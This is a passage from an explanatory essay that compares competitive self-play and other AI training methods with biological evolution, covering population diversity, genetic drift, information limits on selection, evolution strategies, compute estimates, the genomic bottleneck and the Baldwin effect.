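They then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors, and tested the winners against 317 human warriors. The share that a winner could beat or draw with, which they call its generality, rose over the rounds. One warrior reached 84.5%. The winners of different runs also became more alike in behaviour, as measured by their scores against each human warrior. Their code did not, so the runs produced differently written programs that got similar results.

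The number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77% when each new warrior had to face as many as ten previous winners instead of only the latest. When the MAP-Elites grid was replaced with a single cell, so that every candidate competed with every other, the search found weaker warriors in each round, especially in later rounds. Variety during the search therefore helped to produce winners that behaved more alike.

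The convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and on the fitted trend it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. Part of it may be an artifact of how it was measured. As warriors improve, their scores have less room to differ, and two that beat nearly every opponent will have nearly the same list of scores even if one copies itself throughout memory and the other hunts for enemies. All 96 runs also got their mutations from the same language model, which may have kept producing the same ideas, though we would then expect the code to converge too.

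### When language models set their own questions

In a method called R-Zero, two copies of a language model train each other. One copy, the proposer, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the solver, answers each one several times. The proposer's reward is $\min(s, 1 - s)$, where $s$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest, at 0.5, when half the answers match, and zero when they all do, since the problem was probably too easy. R-Zero also penalises problems worded too much like others in the same batch.

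*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that the proposer's variety collapsed almost immediately. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's average accuracy on the new problems rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 0.71 to 0.92 for one with 8 billion. The method discards problems above 0.7 as too easy. Measures of repeated wording hardly changed, so they didn't reveal the collapse. Dineen and colleagues suspect that such a collapse is easier in language than in a game, because a proposer can earn reward from a few templates without any grasp of what makes a problem hard, whereas a Go player has to play well to remain a difficult opponent. Go probably offers less protection than this suggests, since the adversary that fought KataGo for nine rounds used a ring every time.

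Their remedy is to block a random part of the proposer's vocabulary, and to change which part for every batch. The proposer can't rely on a fixed phrase when some of its words may be unavailable next time. The solvers' average scores on six mathematics tests were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary self-play | 15% of vocabulary blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
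| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

Five rounds of ordinary self-play barely changed the larger model's score, but blocking a quarter of the vocabulary added 4.4 points. The smaller model gained about a point under the milder restriction and scored lower under the stronger one, perhaps because it had fewer other ways to express the same thing. Blocking also lowered the score by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer trained a 4-billion-parameter solver.

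To test whether the problems themselves were better, the researchers took the last set of problems from each 8-billion-parameter run and kept only those whose answers another model could confirm. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the more varied problems averaged 41.3 across seven tests, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on the ordinary problems. This is good evidence that variety caused at least part of the gain.

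*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) followed R-Zero for longer and found that its performance declined. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6 before training to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five. Meanwhile, the share of new problems that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell over the same period, so by that measure the problems looked more varied.

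The penalty missed the repetition because it compared problems only within a batch, so the proposer could return to old ones later. It also compared wording, so a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits looked different from one about the wheels of cars and bicycles, though both need the same calculation. R-Diverse therefore keeps a memory of past problems. It translates each new problem into a short program that would solve it, and penalises the proposer if this program is too similar to earlier ones. The solver also trains again on some old problems so that it doesn't forget them.

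With these changes, the score kept rising for all five rounds and reached 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. Li and colleagues had in effect added frequency-dependent selection, because a type of problem became less rewarding as it became more common. Even so, 53% of the problems in the final round repeated earlier ones, down from 59%.

### Separate runs can end up in the same place

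An easy way to get several lineages is to train the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much variety this gives. Its tasks were cooperative, so the results apply to competition only indirectly.

In one task, two agents score by meeting at the same one of four landmarks, all equally good. The researchers trained five groups of four self-play policies. On average, a group's policies covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks, and in one group all four chose the same one. Teiletche and colleagues call this mode collapse, but the average is about what chance would give. If each policy picked a landmark at random, a group of four would cover

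$$4\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4\right) \approx 2.7$$

landmarks on average. The runs were not drawn together so much as free to coincide. A policy gained nothing by choosing a landmark that the others had left, as an animal might gain by moving to an unoccupied feeding ground.

The evidence of collapse is clearer in the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks have to fetch onions, fill a pot, start it, fetch a dish, scoop the soup and serve it. Across 20 self-play policies, 80% of the actions were fetching and loading onions, and none were serving soup. An agent trained to work with these policies scored nothing with its least compatible new partner.

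PopGen instead has a language model describe different ways to play and then write a program for each. Agents trained with these programs as partners averaged a reward of 121 with new partners in Overcooked, compared with 63 for agents trained with the self-play policies. In another test, the researchers always used eight partners but varied how many were distinct. Every agent failed completely with at least one new partner when only one or two were distinct, but the worst result improved considerably with three or more. As with AlphaStar, though, the variety came from outside the training, in this case from a language model's knowledge of how people might play.

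### Is convergence a failure?

Kumar and colleagues compare the convergence in Core War to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions, as mammals and insects did with eyes. On this view, agents may become alike because they have found something that works. Their results support this, because the warriors also got better against human opponents. This view also fits the theory that variety narrows near the best play.

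The same explanation doesn't apply to R-Zero, whose solver got worse as the problems became more repetitive, or to the Overcooked agents that never served soup. Because similarity alone doesn't distinguish these failures from a good general solution, agents also need to be tested with unfamiliar opponents, partners or problems. Such tests can still miss weaknesses. Separately trained Go programs, for example, became very strong but shared a blind spot for rings of stones.

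Natural convergence also leaves a lot of variety. Octopuses and humans have similar eyes but differ in almost everything else, so a change that wiped out one might not affect the other. The varied code in Core War could be a similar reserve, since a small change to a warrior's code can greatly change its behaviour. Two warriors with different code that behave alike now might evolve in different directions if conditions changed, though nobody has yet tested this.

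If the goal is a strong Core War program, convergence on a good one is a success. But the argument from competition to open-ended intelligence assumes, as its fourth premise, that the process keeps enough variety for later solutions to build on. If the competitors all behave alike and change less each round, they pose fewer new problems for one another, however good they are.

The engineered substitutes can slow this narrowing, which in R-Diverse turned a decline into steady improvement. But people decided in advance which differences to protect when they chose the jobs in AlphaStar's league, the number of Malthusian species, the measurements for MAP-Elites and the test for a repeated problem. In nature, new species can create new niches. A new kind of tree feeds insects that specialise in its leaves, and wasps lay their eggs in those insects. AlphaStar's league created almost 900 players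 but still had only three kinds of job when training ended.

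## How do the population sizes and the amount of search compare?

AlphaStar's league built up almost 900 players over 44 days, which is a lot for self-play but would be a very small population for a wild species. A larger population has more variety, and a smaller advantage can still help a mutation spread in it. By this measure self-play seems to be at a severe disadvantage, because it often trains a single network.

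### Luck in small populations

Suppose a rabbit is born with a mutation that makes it slightly faster. It may still drown in a flood before it breeds, or its young may all inherit its other copy of the gene. Genetic drift is the change in how common a gene variant is due to this kind of luck. In a large population, the good and bad luck of many carriers nearly cancels out, but in a small one, luck can eliminate a useful variant or spread a harmful one.

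The number of animals alive, or census size, is a poor guide to the strength of drift. Biologists instead use the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. In the idealised population, numbers stay constant and every adult has the same chance of breeding. If 10 stags father all the calves of 990 hinds, the herd has 1,000 adults but an effective size of only about 40, because half the genes in the next generation come from ten animals. Population crashes also reduce the effective size. A population that numbers 10,000 for nine generations and 100 in the tenth has an effective size of about 920 over those ten generations.

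Estimates of the effective population size of humans are usually around 10,000, even though more than 8 billion of us are alive. They are this low mainly because our ancestors were few for most of their history. Typical estimates are about a million for fruit flies and perhaps a hundred million for the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

In 1962, the geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a single new mutation eventually spreads to the whole population. If each copy of the mutation raises fitness by a fraction $s$, and the population's census and effective sizes are both $N$, the chance is

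$$\frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-4Ns}}$$

A mutation with no effect on fitness has a chance of $1/(2N)$, since each individual carries two copies of the gene and any of the $2N$ copies is equally likely to win out. For a mutation that raises or lowers fitness by one part in 10,000, the formula gives:

| Effective size | Chance for a neutral mutation | Chance for the helpful mutation | Helpful, relative to neutral | Harmful, relative to neutral |
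|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.51% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.0204% | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 0.02% | 400 | practically 0 |

With an effective size of 100, the helpful mutation is almost no more likely than a neutral one to spread through the whole population. At 10,000, it is about four times as likely. Each mutation has a lower chance of spreading in a larger population, but more mutations arise there, in proportion to the number of individuals. These effects cancel for neutral mutations, so the last two columns also show the relative rates at which helpful and harmful mutations accumulate. Even in the largest population, luck eliminates about 9,998 in every 10,000 of these helpful mutations, usually while they are still rare.

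The biologist Michael Lynch has used the pattern in the column for harmful mutations to argue that small populations may have made complex genomes possible. An extra stretch of DNA inside a gene is slightly harmful because it gives mutations one more place to do damage. Bacteria have such large effective populations that selection can remove even slightly harmful additions, and their genomes have stayed compact. Animals and plants have much smaller effective populations, so these additions could spread by drift. Some later became useful, for example in controlling when a gene is active.

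Biologists dispute the evidence for this, partly because related species tend to have similar population sizes and genome structures, which leaves few independent cases to compare. If Lynch is right, though, a larger population isn't always better at producing complexity. Engineers don't need drift for this, since they can give a network as many spare weights as their computing budget allows.

### One network is not a population of one

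Genetic drift comes from chance in which individuals breed and which genes they pass on. Gradient training involves no breeding, because each new version of the network is the old version plus a calculated change. A single network therefore does not have an effective population size of one. If it did, luck would overwhelm any small improvement and KataGo could never have learned Go.

Chance affects self-play training through the results of games. Suppose a small change to a policy raises its win rate from 50% to 50.1%. The typical chance error in a win rate measured over $n$ games is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so the improvement is twice the size of the error only after about a million games. The batch, which is the amount of experience behind each update, therefore acts rather like effective population size, because it limits how small an improvement can be distinguished from noise. This may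 be why the hide-and-seek training failed with much smaller batches.

The training program also uses the same batch to estimate how every weight in the network affects the score. For each action the agent took, it calculates exactly how a small change in each weight would have altered that action's probability. This calculation, called backpropagation, takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. The program then combines the results with the rewards to estimate each weight's effect on the score. The list of these estimates is called the gradient, and it gives the direction in which changing the weights should raise the score fastest.

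A mutation, by contrast, happens regardless of whether it would help, and selection can only favour or eliminate the organism that carries it. In a network with $d$ weights, a small random change typically improves or worsens performance by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much as the best change of the same size. The hide-and-seek network had 1.6 million weights, so a typical random change would have had about 1/1,265 of the effect of the best one, and half of all random changes would have made the network worse.

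This somewhat overstates the difference from nature. Selection in a sexual population acts on thousands of variants at once, and sex keeps reshuffling them into new combinations. Over many generations, each variant therefore tends to spread or disappear according to its average effect. This makes selection much more like following a gradient than it would be if it tested one mutation at a time.

### How much selection can learn in a generation

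Some researchers have tried to measure selection's progress in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. In the 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two parents with 16 children, of whom only two survive to breed. Going from 16 to two means halving the number three times, so selection can provide at most three bits. He put the limit for mammals at about one bit per generation, shared among all the genes.

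The physicist David MacKay had already found a way around this limit. In his model, a genome has $G$ sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Suppose $G$ is 10,000 and the population starts with random genomes. Individuals then have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the worse half of the population dies, the survivors average about 5,040. Sex then shuffles the survivors' genes into new combinations, which restores much of the variation, so selection can act again. The gain per generation is on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits, compared with roughly one bit if new variation comes only from mutation. One objection is that the model adds up the effects of separate genes, while real genes often depend on one another.

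Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They define information by comparing how a population evolves with selection and how it would evolve without it. If selection settles $n$ positions in the DNA that would otherwise each hold one of four letters at random, it has added $2n$ bits. In one generation, the gain $\Delta D$ can't exceed

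$$\Delta D \le k N C, \qquad C = \sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g$$

Here $N$ is the population size, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 if selection acts on both parents. $x_g$ is the share of the population with genotype $g$, and $w_g$ is that genotype's fitness divided by the average. The sum $C$, which they call the cost of selection, measures how unequal the members' fitness is. If half of a sexually reproducing population has a relative fitness of 1.1 and the other half has 0.9, $C$ is about 0.0072. A population of 1,000 could then gain at most 14 bits per generation, and a population of 10,000 at most 145.

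Selection gets closest to this limit when it is weak. Suppose one member of an asexual population of 100 has a useful mutation. To guarantee that the mutation spreads, selection would have to stop all the other members from breeding. That has a cost of $\log_2 100$, or 6.6, and adds 6.6 bits, so each unit of cost adds only one bit. When selection only makes the mutation's carriers slightly more likely to breed, each unit of cost can add up to 100 bits. Much of the cost of strong selection goes toward making the mutation spread quickly, which doesn't affect where the population ends up.

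Weak selection can still have a large effect if it acts on many sites. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, a population of 40 maintained 88 bits spread over 1,000 sites, less than a tenth of a bit at each. Citing Lynch's work, they suggest that multicellular organisms may store information this way as a side effect of their small populations and long genomes.

For a human-like population, they assume an effective size of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, enough in principle to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some later reversed. Even this generous limit is only 0.06 bits per individual per lifetime. The limit per individual doesn't depend on $N$, so a larger population can accumulate more information only because it has more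 individuals.

Training signals can contain more information than this, although the comparison is loose. The result of a game that always ends in a win or a loss provides at most one bit, however long the game lasts. KataGo's training got more from each game because the network also learned to match the moves chosen by its search. A move can provide up to 8.5 bits, since there are 361 points and the option to pass. A language model gets feedback on every piece of text it predicts, and each byte, roughly one character, can provide up to 8 bits.

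These figures are upper limits on how much information the feedback could contain. Hledík and colleagues measure how much selection changes the outcome of evolution, and I know of no comparable figure for a trained network. Much of the feedback may also repeat what the network has already learned. Still, the limits help explain why language models progressed so far so quickly by learning from text, and why learning only from a reward for winning is slow.

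### A million variants of one network

Engineers can also train networks without backpropagation, by a method closer to mutation and selection. POET's walkers learned through an evolution strategy, which scores many randomly altered copies of a network and shifts the original's weights towards the changes that did best.

The next round starts from this single updated network. In symbols, with $M$ for the weights, $E_i$ for the random changes and $f$ for the score,

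$$M_{\text{new}} = M + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i \, f(M + \sigma E_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes and $\alpha$ the size of the update.

A large population matters here because each random change provides little information. If the scores are exact and the changes small, the update's agreement with the gradient is about $\sqrt{N/(N+d)}$ for $N$ copies of a network with $d$ weights. A value of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they point in the same direction. For a network with a million weights, the agreement is about 0.001 with two copies, 0.04 with 1,440 (the largest population in a well-known OpenAI study from 2017), and 0.72 with 1,048,576.

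Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reached that last figure of 1,048,576 on a single graphics processor. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each random change to a table of weights by multiplying two thin strips of random numbers, so a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs 2,000 random numbers per copy instead of a million. All the copies share the original weights, which lets the processor do most of the computation once for the whole group. Training ran at up to 91% of the speed of running the network without training it.

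They trained a small language model from scratch in this way, using only whole numbers. With the largest population, it needed 3.40 bits per byte to encode unfamiliar text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size (lower is better). The two models had different designs, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Training with the largest population also took about 180 times as many processor-hours as backpropagation. A population of two did much worse than the larger ones with the same data.

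Evolution strategies do better when the network is already well trained. Sarkar and colleagues used them to adjust a language model with 1.5 billion weights to solve arithmetic puzzles. It reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for a standard reinforcement learning method given the same hardware and time. They also raised a larger model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. Earlier teams had made such adjustments with only about a hundred variants, perhaps because many different small changes can improve a network that is already nearly right.

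*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), a follow-up to the EGGROLL paper, finds that low-rank random changes are almost as accurate as full ones when the model's weight matrices are wide. Chance variation between the copies of the model is still a problem, and the paper proposes ways to reduce it.

A million copies of this kind are very unlike a million animals. They are all slight variations on one network, and the method discards them after every update, so none can found a lineage or survive by doing something different from the rest. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, as networks get larger and the random changes get suitably smaller, the average update converges to the gradient. A huge population of this kind is therefore mainly a way to estimate a gradient, and it takes a lot of compute. It is useful where backpropagation can't work, such as in a system that includes ordinary computer programs,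 but it doesn't supply the variety that self-play lacks.

### How much computing did evolution do?

Evolution also had far more time and far more organisms than any training run. Several researchers have tried to express its total search as a number of arithmetic operations to compare it with computers.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked what it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems in simulation. They estimated that $10^{19}$ insects are alive at once and gave each 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, for a total of $10^{24}$ neurons. They then multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second in a very simple model, perhaps a thousand times fewer in a more abstract one, and up to about ten billion operations per second in the most detailed.

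They calculated that fitting a billion years into a one-year run would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, or between $3 \times 10^{38}$ and $3 \times 10^{51}$ over the whole year. (Their own inputs give about $10^{34}$ per second at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed $10^{16}$ per second, and they thought that even another century of steady improvement in chips wouldn't close the gap.

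*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses evolution as one of six ways to estimate the computing needed to train an AI system that would transform society. Cotra assumes that our average ancestor had a brain about the size of a nematode's, a tiny worm, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time (quoted in Sempere, 2022, *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*). At 10,000 operations per second each, they performed $10^{25}$ operations per second, or about $10^{41}$ over a billion years (roughly $10^{16}$ seconds).

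Sempere worries that the total includes the animals' brains but not the world they lived in, which a simulation would also have to compute. How much this adds depends on how detailed the world must be. If simulating an animal's surroundings took as much computing as its brain, the total would only double. If it took a thousand times as much, the total would be about $10^{44}$. One reply to Sempere was that the agents might do just as well playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. This is close to Christiano's view that other organisms supply most of the complexity, and the same doubts apply.

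*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the criticisms of Cotra's figure. It suggests an upper bound of $1.79 \times 10^{40}$, using Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy needed to erase a bit of information. Cotra's figure is less than six times larger, a small difference given that other assumptions could change the answer by many powers of ten.

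Rough figures for training runs are much lower:

| Process | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, up to ramp defence | $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ |
| KataGo's self-play training by 2022 | $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under $10^{26}$ |
| Evolution of nervous systems (Cotra) | $10^{41}$ |
| Evolution of nervous systems (Shulman and Bostrom) | $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ |

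The hide-and-seek figure is based on assumptions of 132.3 million episodes of 240 steps, about four agents, and ten million operations per agent per step, with up to ten times more for reusing experience and for the network's design. The KataGo figure is based on 15,000 processor-days at an assumed $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ operations per second. The figure for Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more.

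By Cotra's estimate, evolution used at least $10^{15}$ times as much computation as most of these Claude models, and about $10^{18}$ times as much as KataGo.

### What the gap means

Producing intelligence need not take as much computation as evolution used, because most of that computation had little to do with intelligence. Selection also shaped immune systems, digestion and camouflage, and it often worked against larger brains because they use so much energy. The same lethal mutations kept arising and killing organisms. Shulman and Bostrom think that an engineer could avoid much of this waste, but they could not say whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. An engineer might also test an agent's abilities without simulating its whole life. Gradient-based training reduces the computation further because it uses each trial to adjust every weight.

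The 2026 language models are strong evidence that the saving can be large. They can write working programs and prove new theorems after training on less than a million-billionth of the operations in Cotra's total. But they learned from text written by people, so their training data contains some of the results of evolution's search, which the count of operations leaves out. Their success doesn't show that $10^{26}$ operations would be enough for agents that start without such text.

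The gap matters most for someone who cites evolution as evidence that competition produces intelligence, as the sixth premise of the argument does. Evolution succeeded after an enormous search, and perhaps by luck, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had worked. It is much weaker evidence about what competition would achieve in a search $10^{18}$ times smaller. A defender of the argument has to add that training searches far more efficiently than selection. This is well supported for improving a skill that the agent already has in part, but less clear for discovering something unlike anything in its experience, since a gradient can't point towards a strategy that never occurs in the games. KataGo's training used up to $10^{23}$ operations without solving the problem of the rings, and more games of the same kind would probably have added little.

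## What changes when learned weights are inherited whole?

When training improves how KataGo evaluates positions, the next version starts with that improvement, whereas a fox that has learned where the local rabbits feed does not pass that knowledge to its cubs at birth.

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) describes animals as the product of two nested loops. In the outer loop, selection changes a population's genes over many generations. In the inner loop, experience changes the connections in one animal's brain. The inner loop starts again at every birth, because an animal's learned connections are lost when it dies. Its young may imitate some of its behavior, but their genes don't carry what it learned.

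Self-play usually has only one loop. Each version of the network starts from its predecessor's weights, so it doesn't have to learn the game from the beginning. One could describe this as Lamarckian inheritance, the biologists' term for passing on traits acquired during life. It is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals evolved this way. One could also describe a whole training run as a single very long life.

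This saves an enormous amount of relearning. Zador's argument suggests that it may also have a cost.

### A genome too small for its brain

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in all, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking out one target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

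$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

Listing every connection in the human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the human genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, but it would still be about 15,000 times too small.

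A very simple animal's genome can have room to list every connection in its nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome could list them all many times over. A mammal's genome is too small to do this, so it has to contain rules for wiring a brain, such as instructions for a small circuit that repeats across the cortex.

Zador thinks this restriction may be useful. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, so the same rules seem to suit quite different problems. An engineer who reuses a trained network for a new task usually copies all or most of its weights, including those that suit only the old task.

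Even with the bottleneck, animals are born with a lot of skill. A colt can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. A species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth should outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to reach the same level. Learning is an advantage when it improves adult performance. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where fruit grows locally.

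The bottleneck depends on the size of the genome relative to the brain. The human genome could hold more than a hundred copies of OpenAI's hide-and-seek network at 32 bits per weight. An engineer who wanted a similar bottleneck for such a network would have to give it a genome far smaller than the human one.

### Building a network from a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, did this. (Zador was one of the colleagues.) They repeated three steps:

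1. Train a full-sized network on a task for a short time.
2. Train one or more much smaller networks, which serve as the genome, to reproduce its weights. The genome receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.
3. Use the genome to build a new full-sized network, including any mistakes the genome makes, and start again.

The genome has too few weights of its own to store every connection, so it has to encode patterns among the connections. The researchers then measured how well the networks it built recognised images before any further training.

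| Task | Weights in full network | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights would get 10% on either task. Accuracy on the digit task fell to that level when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the genome had encoded how the weights were arranged as well as their typical sizes.

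The method also worked with reinforcement learning. In the video game BeamRider, networks played almost perfectly from the first game even after 3,500-fold compression. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged animal is rewarded for running forward. Ordinary training often produced animals that tumbled along or slid on their backs, but those controlled by networks built from a genome at 4.9-fold compression ran normally. Shuvaev and colleagues then increased gravity by half. The compressed networks did badly at first, but they adapted much faster than networks that had inherited all their weights, which had to unlearn their odd gaits. The bottleneck seems here to have filtered out behaviors that worked only in one setting.

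Transfer between image tasks was less consistent. A network built from a genome trained on digits learned about clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. A genome trained on photographs helped a network learn house numbers as much as copying all the weights did, with 92 times fewer values. A network that inherited only its first layer through the genome reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when that layer was copied directly. Passing on only the last two layers slowed learning. Apparently, the early layers detect features that are useful in many pictures, while the last ones are specific to the old task.

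On the photographs, though, compression gave the networks a head start but didn't make them better learners. From there, they improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that level from random weights. The follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), also found that networks built this way could perform as well with much more compressible weights. Both studies support the idea that a small genome can hold a lot of skill, but they provide much less support for the idea that it produces a better ability to learn.

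The method also writes what the network has learned back into the genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge animals can't do. To do the same, an animal would have to work backwards through learning and development to find the genetic change that would have produced the skill it has just learned. A self-play network avoids this problem because the same weights store what it inherits and what it learns.

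### The Baldwin effect

Learning can affect evolution even when no learned trait gets into the genes. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and Hinton and Nowlan built a very simple simulation of it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each organism has a brain with 20 possible connections, and one gene for each. A gene can fix its connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it to learning. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible brains is useful, and a brain with 19 connections right is no better than one with none. Without learning, selection can't favor any organism over another until one happens to get all 20 right.

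In the simulation, 1,000 organisms each get 1,000 learning trials. On each trial, an organism sets its undecided connections at random, and if it hits on the good brain, it keeps it. Its fitness is

$$1 + \frac{19n}{1000}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials it has left when it succeeds. An organism with even one connection fixed wrongly can never succeed, so its fitness stays at 1. For organisms whose fixed genes are all correct, the averages work out like this:

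| Connections left to learning | Chance of finding the good brain | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | practically certain | 19.4 |
| 2 | practically certain | 19.9 |
| 0 | born with it | 20 |

With learning, organisms that inherit only part of the solution can gain an advantage, where before only the complete solution gave one. Half the genes in the starting population are undecided and a quarter are wrong, so only about three organisms in 1,000 have no wrong gene. Those few can succeed by learning, and they leave more offspring. Among their descendants, the ones with more connections correctly fixed succeed sooner, so selection gradually puts most of the solution into the genes, even though nothing an organism learns changes its genes directly.

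Having two connections left to learn lowers fitness by less than half a percent, so there is little pressure to fix the last few genetically. Hinton and Nowlan noticed this in their simulation too. They also found that evolution without learning never solved the problem. Even an organism born with the solution would usually fail to pass it on, because its offspring would get a mixture of right and wrong genes.

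*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) calls the speed-up an illusion that comes from how the model works. The number of trials gives some reason to suspect this, since a thousand organisms with a thousand trials each can make a million guesses per generation, which is about the number of possible brains. Hinton and Nowlan answer that a guess uses far fewer of an animal's resources than producing another animal does. This is a good answer for biology, but in a computer both kinds of trial take processor time.

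They also point out that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have trouble finding a path and the organism can recognise success. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, adds that learning has costs as well as benefits. For example, a newborn that has to learn to avoid snakes may be killed before it learns. Because of these costs, selection favours genes that make a learned skill innate.

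### Training with an outer loop

Some AI systems do have two loops, though most of them pass on learned weights. In population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, many networks train at the same time with different settings, such as how far each update moves the weights. The algorithm periodically compares the networks' scores. When a network is doing badly, the algorithm replaces its weights and settings with those of a better one, makes small random changes to the settings, and resumes training.

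Gradients therefore change the weights, and something like mutation and selection changes the training settings. The population tries many settings in the time of a single training run, because each new setting starts from a partly trained network instead of a random one. But this can favour settings that only help in the short term. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), good hand-made schedules often keep updates large for much of training and then shrink them. Smaller updates tend to give a quick gain, so a population that copies whichever network is ahead can shrink them too early and end up with worse networks.

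DeepMind used the same method to evolve the rewards its agents learned from. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents on a capture-the-flag version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flags on a randomly generated map, and the one with more captures after five minutes wins. One result after thousands of actions gives an agent very little to learn from, and agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing.

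Each agent had its own internal reward, which assigned a value to events that score points in the game, such as capturing a flag. In the inner loop, the agent learned to maximise this reward. In the outer loop, altered copies of agents that won more often replaced agents that won less often, so the internal rewards evolved towards ones that led to winning.

These agents became better than strong human players. A team of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Two professional games testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of their games. Part of the agents' advantage was faster reactions, as they responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds and humans took 559. The agents still won more often when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level. A comparison agent that trained by self-play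 with hand-tuned rewards stopped improving before it reached the level of strong human players.

Animals have similar internal rewards, such as hunger and pain. Evolution shaped these rewards because they led to offspring, and they guide learning long before an animal has any. But a newborn has to be able to learn from them. In capture the flag, an altered copy inherited its parent's trained weights as well as its reward, so the population never had to find rewards that would help a beginner learn quickly.

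Evolved robot bodies are closer to nature in this respect. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), Gupta and colleagues evolved the bodies of simulated creatures and had each creature learn to control its body by reinforcement learning. Offspring inherited an altered version of the parent's body but started with a random controller. Later bodies were easier to learn to control, even though selection depended only on performance at the end of learning. Descendants therefore learned behaviour earlier in life than their ancestors had, which is a Baldwin effect in bodies. It happened because every generation had to learn again, so a body that made learning easier was an advantage.

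Learning also reduces the number of generations needed to evolve a robot's body. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, robots that could learn after birth took 8 generations to reach speeds that took 21 generations without learning. The learning robots used many more trials in total, so learning has the advantage if building robots is the main expense.

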